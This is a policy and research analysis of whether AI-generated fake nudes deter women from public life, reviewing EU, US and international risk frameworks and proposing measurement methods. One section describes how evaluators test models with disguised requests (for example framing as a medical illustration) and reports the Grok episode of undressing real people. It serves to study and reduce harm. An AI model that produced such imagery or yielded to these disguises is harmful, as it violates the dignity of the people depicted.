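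### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a poor test of deterrence

If synthetic imagery suddenly became scarcer, researchers could check whether more women then entered public life. After the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed and MrDeepfakes closed in spring 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no statistically significant fall in activity on any of the three sites they studied, so these events may not provide that test.

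They compared activity in each section for synthetic imagery with a synthetic control, their estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For posts, the difference in week *t* is

*G*ₜ = *Y*ₜ − (*a*₁*X*₁ₜ + *a*₂*X*₂ₜ + …).

Here *Y*ₜ is the number of posts in the section for synthetic imagery, and the *X*s are the numbers of posts in the same site's sections for other pornography. The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are zero or more and add up to one. A program chooses them so that the weighted mix of the *X*s follows *Y* as closely as possible before 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the bill.

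To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how far each one diverged from its mix after the law, adjusting for how closely the two had matched before. With 50 comparison sections, the *p*-value is 1 in 51, or about 0.02, if the section the law actually targeted ranks first.

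| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |
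| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro leave two of the sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They count the result for 4chan as significant because a p-value of 0.10 was the lowest possible with so few sections, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. An incident had taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. There is therefore stronger evidence that activity increased than that the American law or the closure caused the increase.

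Former users of MrDeepfakes may account for some of the new posts, but probably not all. The site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. The comparison is rough because MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average towards the end, and a post on one site may contain more images than a post on another.

These events tell us little about whether synthetic imagery deters people. Any effect they had on participation by reducing the threat would be

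(change in the threat) × (change in participation for each unit of threat).

We want to know the second factor, but if the first is zero, the product is zero whether synthetic imagery deters nobody or thousands of women. Suppose just as many American women stood for office after the spring of 2025 as before. We would expect that either way, because the images were no scarcer.

A change in the number of candidates would be just as hard to interpret. The law might have reassured some women, while the publicity around it might have alerted others to a danger they had not considered. The law also applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected American women to use as a comparison. Activity on these sites is a poor measure of the threat to politicians. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan's request board and found that 86% asked for synthetic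 sexual imagery, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

### An experiment with three groups

A randomised experiment could separate the fear of synthetic imagery from the fear of other abuse. Researchers would recruit women who might stand for office and assign each to one of three groups. The first group would read about a politician who appeared in synthetic sexual imagery, the second about a politician who received insults and threats, and the third about a politician's work, with no mention of abuse. All the participants would then say whether they were willing to stand.

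Let *w*ₛ, *w*ₒ and *w*ₙ be the shares of people willing to stand for office after reading about synthetic imagery, ordinary abuse and neither, respectively. Then *w*ₙ − *w*ₛ is the effect of reading about synthetic imagery, and *w*ₒ − *w*ₛ is how much more it deters people than reading about ordinary abuse does. Most existing experiments compare only one kind of abuse with none, so they can't estimate the second difference.

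The two texts about abuse would need to match in length, in the number of attackers and in how long the attacks went on. Otherwise, researchers might find only that a long campaign frightens people more than a few rude messages. But they shouldn't try to make the two attacks equally humiliating, because humiliation may be the reason a fake nude deters people.

Three groups would still not isolate the effect of AI, since a woman might react just as strongly to a fake made without it. A fourth group could read about the same image made with ordinary editing software, much as Dan compared cheapfakes with deepfakes. A fifth could read about a politician who suffered both ordinary abuse and synthetic imagery. If reading about both deterred barely more women than reading about ordinary abuse alone, the two threats would mostly deter the same women, like the 40 in the invented example.

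Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of women are willing to stand for office after reading about neither kind of abuse, 8% after reading about ordinary abuse and 7% after reading about synthetic imagery. Detecting the one-point difference between the last two takes about 10,900 women per group, or nearly 33,000 across the three groups. Measuring willingness before and after women read the text, as Bondeli did, could reduce the total to roughly 8,000.

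The researchers could also measure outcomes that are more common than a willingness to stand. They could ask what advice each woman would give a friend, since Nielsen found that reading about harassment changed women's advice. They could invite participants to join a public directory of potential candidates, with or without a photograph. A woman who joined but withheld her picture would be responding much as the Korean teachers did, and the researchers would miss that response if they asked only about willingness to stand.

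Many participants will already have heard about Korea, Grok or a local case, so the researchers should record what each woman knows before she reads anything. If the article has no effect on women who already knew that a single portrait is enough to make a fake, that knowledge may have deterred them before the experiment began.

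## Do current AI risk assessments and evaluations count this harm?

Most current AI risk assessments count abusive images but not the people who withdraw from public life because of them. Several cover rights that a deterred person loses, such as free expression, so an assessor could include deterrence. But none of the main European, American or international texts gives it a separate category. When AI companies test their models for this kind of abuse, they measure whether a model will make the images.

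### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots, carry "systemic risk". To count as systemic, a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

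Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way for companies to meet these duties. Every company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
2. loss of human control over a model
3. large-scale cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

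Of the risks in the Code, harmful manipulation is the only one that could plausibly include deterring people from public life. The Code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An organised campaign to drive women out of politics with fake nudes might fit this definition. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) similarly describes sexualised attacks on women in public roles as designed to discredit them and deter them from taking part. But the definition doesn't seem to fit when a man makes a fake nude of a colleague to show his friends, because he isn't pursuing a strategy. It also doesn't seem to fit when a woman stays out of politics because she has heard of such cases, since nobody has deceived or targeted her.

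Companies must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possible risks that draws on examples in the Code. These examples include risks to freedom of expression, democratic processes, privacy and non-discrimination, as well as risks from non-consensual intimate images. Because the Code lists the images separately from the rights that deterrence damages, each company has to notice for itself that the images can damage those rights by deterring people from public life.

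### Would deterrence pass the Code's test?

After compiling the list, a company decides which risks are systemic. Deterrence has many of the features that the Code says contribute to a systemic risk. It grows with a model's reach, it is hard to reverse, and a few attackers can frighten many people. An image can also spread faster than anyone can remove it.

To count as systemic in the legal sense, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but AI tools for undressing people in photographs have existed for years. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that an app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users in the 2010s. A company could reasonably argue that its newest model adds nothing to a danger that much weaker models already pose. Oddly, this argument becomes easier to make as the tools become cheaper and more widespread.

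However, Grok stood out more because its pictures appeared in public threads than because of its skill at undressing people. The Code tells companies to consider how they release a model, how many people use it, and what software it becomes part of. A company that took those instructions seriously might conclude that its model created a new risk even if the underlying skill was old. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle where poor data prevent a full assessment, as they do for deterrence. But that principle applies only to risks that already meet the Code's definition of systemic.

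Another rule makes gradual harm easy to overlook. A company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for a risk if it can treat its new model as "similarly safe" to an older one. It can do so if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and poses no materially different danger. The older model can be one that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is sensible for a danger such as a biological weapon, where a new model that can't help an amateur build one is as safe as an older model that couldn't. It works less well for a harm that accumulates, because a model that produces fake nudes at the same rate as its predecessor still adds to the number in circulation.

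Meta hasn't signed the Code. xAI, which develops Grok, has signed only the safety chapter, according to a newsletter issue titled *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. So xAI has at least promised to follow that chapter's procedure for finding other risks.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office explained to signatories how records of what people do with a released model could help them assess systemic risk. Such records could show how often users ask for sexual pictures of politicians, but not what the politicians did next. A company also has no such records when people run its model on their own computers.

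### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some of these systems (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban, which covers AI systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

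A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without much technical modification, and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A user breaks the ban by deliberately using any AI system to make the material.

The ban doesn't depend on a risk assessment, so nobody has to show that the images deter anyone. The regulation's preamble lists the harms lawmakers had in mind, including damage to victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, and "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms". These are all harms to the person in the picture. The preamble doesn't mention women who withdraw from public life because they fear being pictured this way, though the Parliament's own research service described the deterrent purpose of such attacks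 a few months later.

The preamble does mention free expression, but only as a right that the ban restricts. Lawmakers defend this restriction by listing the rights that the ban protects, including dignity, privacy and equality between women and men. They could have added that a woman who stays silent for fear of a fake nude also loses some of her freedom of expression. Free expression would then count both for and against the ban. The omission didn't stop this law from passing, but it could matter if a court has to decide whether a broader ban is proportionate.

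The ban also leaves out some images that might deter people from public life. It doesn't apply to a realistic picture of a partly undressed woman if her intimate parts are covered, so it usually wouldn't apply to a fake of a member of parliament in a bikini. Many people used Grok to make roughly this kind of picture. Other laws may still cover such pictures.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

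On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026, with Benjamin Shultz) reports that the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The sites still online aren't necessarily breaking the law, because a service that reliably obtained consent would be legal. But most of the sites seem to rely on users ticking a box to say they have permission.

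Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices don't cover the new ban, so companies can't use them to learn which safeguards count as reasonable.

### Impact assessments for fundamental rights

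The AI Act requires fundamental-rights impact assessments, which seem a natural place to consider deterrence, for systems other than image generators. Public authorities must carry one out when they use a "high-risk" system, as must organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set their insurance prices. According to a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, systems that generate synthetic images belong to a separate group, whose makers must mark their output as artificial.

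A city council that used AI to decide who received housing benefit would therefore have to consider the applicants' rights. Someone running a nudification app, which may now be illegal, would have no such duty towards the women in the photographs. The duty won't apply even to the systems it covers until December 2027 at the earliest, because the 2026 regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

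### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to covering deterrence. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. "Systemic risk" has a wider meaning here than in the AI Act because the risk doesn't have to come from advanced AI.

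The article requires companies to consider illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. They must also consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and negative effects related to gender-based violence. If women stopped posting about politics because users were digitally undressing them in photographs, a platform could report this as a harm to fundamental rights, an effect on civic discourse, or an effect related to gender-based violence. The law's preamble gives the misuse of a service through "methods for silencing speech" as an example of a risk to fundamental rights.

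Still, the law doesn't name withdrawal from debate, and it requires companies to weigh the severity and probability of each risk without specifying how to count people who say nothing. An assessment could address gender-based violence by reporting how many abusive posts the platform removed. That figure would be useful, but it could rise because moderators were working faster or because abuse was getting worse, and in neither case would it show whether women were posting less.

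These assessments matter more now that chatbots are part of social networks. Under the 2026 regulation, they are the starting point for examining any AI system built into a very large platform, such as Grok on X. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

A platform is well placed to detect some deterrence, since it can see who posted photographs before and after a new feature appeared. But Article 34 covers only the risks from each company's own service. Suppose a local politician leaves Instagram because she found a gateway page about herself on an obscure website. The website is too small for Article 34 to apply, and Instagram didn't cause the problem, so her departure may not appear in anyone's assessment.

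### American and international guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024. One of the twelve risks it lists is obscene, degrading or abusive content, which includes intimate images made without consent. According to the guide, these images affect women and sexual minorities most, and the consequences can include worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. It considers these consequences only for the people depicted. NIST's more general framework for AI risk, published in 2023, mentions harm to democratic participation. An organisation that used both documents could connect such images to that harm, but nothing in the list of twelve risks would prompt it to.

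HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024, is a method for assessing how any AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor studies the system's context, consults people whom it may affect, judges the risks and plans how to reduce them. None of these steps is specific to deepfakes or deterrence, but the assessor has to judge how serious a harm is for each person, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. A small harm to a great many people can therefore count for a lot. The method accompanies a treaty that commits governments to protect people's "fair access to and participation in public debate". Of all these texts, HUDERIA probably gives assessors the most scope to count deterrence, but using it is voluntary.

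The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discusses non-consensual intimate imagery as a criminal use of AI, alongside scams, fraud and blackmail. It says such harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. None of the report's eight main risks is about people withdrawing from public life.

| Text | Does it name sexual images made without consent? | Nearest wording to deterrence |
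|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition of systemic risk | No | Harm to fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Code of Practice | Yes, as an example | Risks to free expression and democratic processes |
| AI Act, ban on nudification | Yes | None; the preamble lists harms to the person depicted |
| AI Act, fundamental-rights impact assessment | No | Harm to people affected by a high-risk system |
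| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Not by name, but it covers illegal content and gender-based violence | Effects on civic discourse and free expression |
| NIST's generative AI guide | Yes | Psychological harm to the person depicted |
| HUDERIA | No | Effects on human rights and democracy |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Yes | None among its eight main risks |

### Why laboratories set their thresholds elsewhere

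The leading AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain threshold. These frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, keeps this focus even though it draws mainly on the EU's Code, which lists many possible risks. Its stated aim is to address "potential catastrophic risks".

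Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks an AI ability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles other harms through its usage rules, content filters and monitoring.

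There is a good argument for this division. A company can't undo an engineered pandemic, so it needs to know before release whether its model could help cause one. But if the model turns out to make fake nude images of real people, the company can add a filter the next day. A framework that covered every harm might also take too much attention away from the worst ones.

The argument is weaker for images that have already spread and for candidates who have already decided not to stand, because a filter won't undo the spread or the decision. It also assumes that someone will notice the harm after release and correct it. That assumption holds for images, which victims report, but few people who decide against a political career tell an AI company.

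A threshold for severe events would miss deterrence even if the total harm were very large. For example, if a hypothetical one million women were considering a public role and fear of fake images kept 2% of them out, public life would lose 20,000 women without a death or a single event that could be dated.

The loss looks even smaller when each company assesses only its own tool. Suppose 20 equally good tools can make the images. If one company withdrew its tool, users would switch to another, and perhaps none of the 20,000 women would change her mind. Each company could truthfully report that its tool made almost no difference, even though the 20 tools together caused the whole loss.

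### How to test a model for sexual images of real people

Laboratories test for this kind of imagery, but usually as part of routine content safety. They describe these tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. For example, OpenAI's 2025 system card for its video generator Sora 2 gives separate results for sexual content that uses a real person's likeness.

A tester starts with a set of requests. Some ask for a named celebrity in a sexual scene, while others supply a photograph and ask the model to remove the clothes. The tester may disguise the aim, for example by asking for a medical illustration or a wet T-shirt, and usually adds harmless requests, such as a portrait of a swimmer, to check that the model doesn't refuse too much. People or another AI model then judge the results. The two main measures are

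refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

success rate = realistic sexual images of the person ÷ all harmful requests.

The refusal rate and the success rate don't have to add up to 100%. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the other 100 produce 60 clothed or unrecognisable figures and 40 realistic fakes, the refusal rate is 90% and the success rate is 4%.

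A low success rate can be less reassuring than it looks, because users can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If 4% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one fake. In practice the attempts aren't independent. A persistent user learns which wording works, which raises the chance, but a good filter may block the same photograph every time.

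Mantzarlis and Shultz ran a simple version of this test on ten nudification sites for their December 2026 article. They uploaded one photorealistic picture to each. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The refusal rate was therefore zero, and the success rate was at least 60%, since the testers counted only what they could get without paying.

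Mantzarlis and Shultz used an AI-generated image of a person who doesn't exist so that they wouldn't have to make a fake nude of a real person without her consent. That was the right decision, but it limits what they can conclude. The ban protects only identifiable people, and a site could claim that it would have recognised a politician and refused. Nothing in the test suggests that the sites would have refused, but the test can't rule that out. Regulators will face the same problem unless they find volunteers willing to let testers use their photographs.

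### What a model test leaves out

At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, change and run. Testing Qwen through a service Alibaba controls would also test Alibaba's filters, which someone running their own copy can leave out. Even if the downloaded model refuses in a test, users can retrain it later to comply. A test on the day of release can't cover the tens of thousands of altered versions that people have made of models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.

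The safety chapter of the EU's Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires evaluators to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and to test a model with the tools that people are likely to attach to it. But these standards apply only to risks that a company has identified as systemic, and the chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. It could therefore exclude a small image model that is very good at making fake nude images of people.

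Ding and colleagues list eleven kinds of technology that help people make and spread AI-generated intimate images. A model test examines one of them, or two if it includes the app people use to access the model. The other nine are training data, sites and channels that distribute the images, forums where users teach one another, search engines, advertising networks, app stores, sites that host models for developers, basic internet services and payment processors. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the nudification sites depended on Google and on Cloudflare, a company that helps keep websites online, and saw advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. If a search engine stopped listing the sites, fewer people might use them, but the rate at which models refuse requests would stay the same.

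Ding and colleagues also mention a "gendered chilling effect" on victims, but their map of technologies doesn't try to measure it. A model test can't measure it, because it only assesses the capability of one tool at a time, and capability is only the first link in the chain from a software tool to someone deciding not to serve in parliament.

A company could greatly improve its evaluation results without affecting deterrence. Suppose it cuts its model's success rate at making fakes from 40% to 1%. If most of the people who wanted fakes move to another tool, politicians will appear in about as many fakes as before. Even if they don't move, and politicians appear in fewer fakes, a woman thinking of standing for the council may never hear about the improvement, though she will probably have heard about Grok.

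## How could an assessment count people who are deterred?

An assessor could estimate how many people an AI system keeps out of public life by multiplying four numbers. Researchers know one of the four so poorly that the answer could be zero. The calculation is still useful because it shows which missing fact matters most, and researchers have several practical ways to look for it.

### Evaluating a model, its users and society

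*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed evaluating AI at three levels: capability (what a model can do), human interaction (the people who use an AI system or see what it produces), and systemic impact (effects on society, the economy and the environment).

Their main example was misinformation. A test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether these errors mislead readers depends on who the readers are and how the product presents its answers. Whether the public loses trust in the news also depends on other factors, including whether anyone checks facts.

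Deterrence involves all three levels. A model's ability to make fake nudes belongs to the first. A woman who finds a fake of herself and closes her account has seen what the system produced, so an evaluator could study her at the second. But a woman who reads about the case and decides not to stand for office may never have used the system or seen any of its images. Her decision can appear only at the third level. Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions but become clear across a society. Anticipatory deterrence would be one of these harms if it made each of many women slightly less likely to stand.

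They also suggested that developers are best placed to test capabilities, while companies that build products can study their users. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study society because they may have access to public data and can follow changes for years. For example, a national statistics agency could survey women who might one day join a council, which an AI company would struggle to do.

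*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates what evaluators can measure in a model by itself from what they can measure only in society. It discusses fake intimate images in both categories, first as sensitive content that a model might produce and then as abuse that particularly affects women and girls. But it focuses on "active, measurable, harmful impacts", and a private decision not to stand for office does not easily fit that description. It also recommends asking affected people about consent. An evaluator can ask someone who appears in a fake, but not an unknown reader who was put off politics by the news.

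Evaluators have mostly worked at the first level. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of evaluations of generative AI considered the wider context. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of how researchers measure ethical problems in AI, found a large gap between where researchers measure harm and where people experience it.

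Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used Solaiman's categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* to examine 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and the outsiders' averaged 2.64. Sensitive content, the category that includes fake nudes, received the most consistent attention. But Reuel and colleagues left out Solaiman's societal categories because those effects depend on how people deploy a model, so their review can't show how often anyone looks for them. One developer told them that companies often run social evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

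Interest in the third level is growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), discussed by more than 100 conference participants, reports that nudification incidents have "greatly increased" and calls for evaluations of their effects on society. It describes research on AI's social effects in general as "greatly under-emphasized". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and that AI researchers should borrow methods from the social sciences. For deterrence, this means deciding which people, act and threat to study before choosing a number to track.

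### Four numbers to multiply

Once an assessor has made those choices, the estimate is

people deterred = *E* × *r* × *f* × *a*.

Here *E* is the number of potential entrants, such as women who might stand for a council in the next five years. The second term, *r*, is the share of them for whom AI has made public life seem riskier. The third, *f*, is the average fall in that group's probability of entering, compared with a world where older kinds of abuse continue but generative AI doesn't exist. The last, *a*, is the share of that fall attributable to the system being assessed.

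Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 women might enter public life and AI has raised the perceived risk for 40% of them, or 20,000. If their probability of entering falls by 5 percentage points, AI deters 1,000 women. If one system is responsible for between 10% and 50% of that effect, it deters between 100 and 500. If the probability doesn't fall, the system deters nobody, even though 20,000 women perceive a greater risk.

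| Fall in the probability of entering | Women deterred if 10% is attributable | Women deterred if 50% is attributable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 20 | 100 |
| 2.5 points | 50 | 250 |
| 5 points | 100 | 500 |

If the fall *f* could be anything from 0 to 5 points, the estimate runs from 0 to 500, and most of that uncertainty comes from *f*. If researchers learned that the system's share was exactly 30%, the estimate would still run from 0 to 300. If they instead learned that the fall was exactly 2.5 points, it would run from 50 to 250, and they could rule out zero.

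If 10% of the women would otherwise have entered, a fall of 5 points means that half of them have given up. The fall can't be larger than the original probability. If only 1% would have entered, *f* can be at most one point, and the top of the range drops from 500 to 100. An assessor who increases *E* by including everyone who has ever thought about politics therefore has to use a smaller *f*, because most of those people would never have stood.

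Published research doesn't rule out a value of zero for *f*. In Germany, news of rising attacks did not make politically interested women less willing to stand. The American experiment with explicit deepfakes found no evidence that seeing them lowered participants' own ambition. But neither study rules out a fall of several points among women asked by a party to stand, because neither followed anyone to that decision. *f* could even be negative, since some threats make women more determined to enter. If *f* were −1 point and half of it were attributable to the system, the formula would give −100, meaning 100 extra entrants.

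The second term is uncertain too, although researchers could measure it more easily. In the 2024 British survey, 33% of women were somewhat or very afraid of deepfake pornography. That figure isn't *r*, because the survey didn't ask them whether AI had made public life seem more dangerous.

The formula counts only people who never enter public life. To cover politicians already in office, *E* would be their number and *f* the fall in their probability of standing again or speaking about a particular subject. An assessor should report these results separately, because a total that adds resignations to unwritten posts would mean very little.

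### Which people and subjects are missing

Two threats could each deter 100 women and have very different effects on public life. One might deter women of every background at the same rate, while the other deterred mostly women from a small minority. An assessor can compare a group's share of the loss with its share of the people who would otherwise have entered:

*R* = group's share of people deterred ÷ group's share of people who would otherwise have entered.

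If *R* is 1, the group loses people at the average rate. Suppose that 1,000 women would enter public life without the threat, including 100 from immigrant backgrounds. The threat deters 100 women, including 30 from immigrant backgrounds. Then *R* is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. The threat deters 30% of the women from immigrant backgrounds and about 8% of the other women.

The same ratio can be calculated for subjects of debate. If migration accounts for 10% of what politicians would otherwise say in public but 30% of what fear stops them from saying, *R* is again 3. Swedish evidence suggests that the losses are uneven across both people and subjects. Uppsala University's *Fear silences women politicians in public debate* (2026) describes a study by Sandra Håkansson and Cecilia Josefsson, who analysed 43,000 survey responses from politicians over ten years. Women were significantly more likely than men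 to stay silent for fear of threats or harassment, particularly about migration and gender equality. Politicians with an immigrant background were also more likely to avoid public statements. The responses concern threats and harassment in general, so they don't show that synthetic imagery has the same pattern.

An assessor should report *R* beside the total, because *R* is the same whether 3 of 10 deterred women come from a group or 3,000 of 10,000 do. *R* is also unreliable in small samples. If a survey found only ten deterred women, three of them from immigrant backgrounds, reclassifying one woman would change *R* from 3 to 2 or 4. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that, when harms from AI are gradual, an average can hide a group that suffers badly, but a poorly designed search for such groups can find harm that isn't there.

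### Should exaggerated fear count?

Bondeli found that most Americans overestimate how many local politicians receive death threats, and women might also overestimate the danger from deepfakes. If that fear keeps a woman out of public life, the loss is the same as if she had judged the risk correctly, though a company could argue that it shouldn't answer for fears that its product doesn't justify. Her overestimate matters mainly because it calls for a different remedy.

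An experiment could measure how much of the deterrent effect comes from exaggerated fear. Suppose women who read about deepfakes become 5 percentage points less likely to stand for election, while women who also read how few councillors have appeared in them become only 2 points less likely. Then 3 of the 5 points come from overestimating the risk, and better information could remove them. Removing the other 2 would take fewer deepfakes or better support for the women they depict.

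This works only if somebody knows the true risk. Audits miss images on WhatsApp and on private devices, so a figure based on them would probably be too low. Women who misjudge the odds may still be right about the consequences. Some of the women Sultana and colleagues interviewed expected to be blamed for an image even by people who knew it was fake. If that is what would happen, they aren't exaggerating the harm.

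Research on crime offers a precedent. *Estimating the economic and social costs of the fear of crime* separates the cost of expecting to become a victim from the cost of the crime itself, and includes changes in behaviour among the losses. But it concentrates on estimating a provisional money value for health losses, and only discusses possible methods for valuing the changes in behaviour, which are the part most like deterrence.

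A more troubling problem is that measuring fear may spread it. The questions about death threats in Bondeli's survey may have made people less supportive of a friend's candidacy, and news coverage of an audit reaches far more people than a survey does. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about people's plans before mentioning any danger, and by leaving the threat questions out of some questionnaires to see whether those questions change the other answers. When they publish, they can say how rare live fakes are and where to get help. These precautions may not be enough, so an assessor should have a use for the results before running a study that could alarm people.

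### How much deterrence belongs to one system?

Sometimes the system responsible is obvious, as it was with Grok's pictures on X. According to *BODYBENCH* (2026), independent audits of the January 2026 episode found that more than half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them.

The source is usually harder to find, as in Gráinne Seoige's case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which developers put identifiable patterns into a model's output so that investigators can trace images back to it. Researchers still have to work out how to standardise this and protect users' privacy. Tracing would also reveal only a system's share of the images, which could be a poor guide to how much it deters people. A system that made 5% of the fakes but appeared in most of the news stories might have done more to deter women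 than all its competitors.

Suppose that 20 interchangeable tools together deter 1,000 women, and that any one of them alone would have deterred just as many. Removing any one tool wouldn't reduce the number of women deterred, so even perfect tracing wouldn't show how to divide responsibility among the tools.

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. To calculate it, we imagine adding the tools one at a time, in every possible order, and assign each tool the average difference it makes when added. Here the first tool added makes all the difference and the rest make none. Each of the 20 tools comes first in a twentieth of the orders, so each is assigned a twentieth of the total, or 50 women. This division treats identical tools equally, and the shares add up to the total. But it doesn't predict what would happen if one company withdrew its tool, which a regulator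 may need to know, so an assessment should report that figure too.

The division is more complicated when it includes everyone else involved. Ding and colleagues point out that some US state laws against making such images don't clearly define who in the AI supply chain counts as a "creator". The developer of a model, the person who adapted it and the owner of a nudification app could each blame the others.

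An assessor needs *a* when considering what one company should do. A government considering a law that covers every tool can use the first three terms alone, which in the example give a range from 0 to 1,000 women.

### Would people misuse the estimate?

A range from 0 to 500 is easy to quote selectively, since campaigners could cite only the 500 and AI companies only the 0. Caveats also tend to disappear, as they did when UN Women publicised a 50% rise in self-censorship. If a company could face penalties because people say they are afraid, its competitors and critics would have a reason to encourage people to say so.

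Assessors can make it harder to tailor a test to a desired result by choosing the outcome, the comparison group and the threshold for action before they see any data. They should prefer evidence of what people did to evidence of how they felt. For gradual harms, Li and colleagues similarly argue that an assessor must name a specific bad outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. Newspapers may still print the largest number, but readers can check whether the assessor changed the test to get it.

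Leaving deterrence out of an assessment because it is hard to measure also distorts the result, since the total then treats that harm as zero. Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty of detecting gradual harms isn't evidence that they are absent. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI repeatedly, whereas a deterred woman may never have used it, but she is easy to overlook for the same reasons. No striking event draws attention to her, her decision has many possible causes, and researchers have to choose a baseline to compare it with.

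Assessors should not have to count every harm that anyone could imagine, but deterrence has a stronger case for being counted than most because there is evidence of people changing their behaviour. Korean teachers withheld their photographs, and Swedish politicians avoided subjects that attracted threats. The size of the effect on who enters public life is unknown, so an assessor can write "not yet estimated" instead of leaving a blank.

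*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses a related "evidence dilemma". Acting early against a risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk. One option is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak sign of deterrence could justify a modest response, such as helping candidates remove images, while restricting a product would need much stronger evidence.

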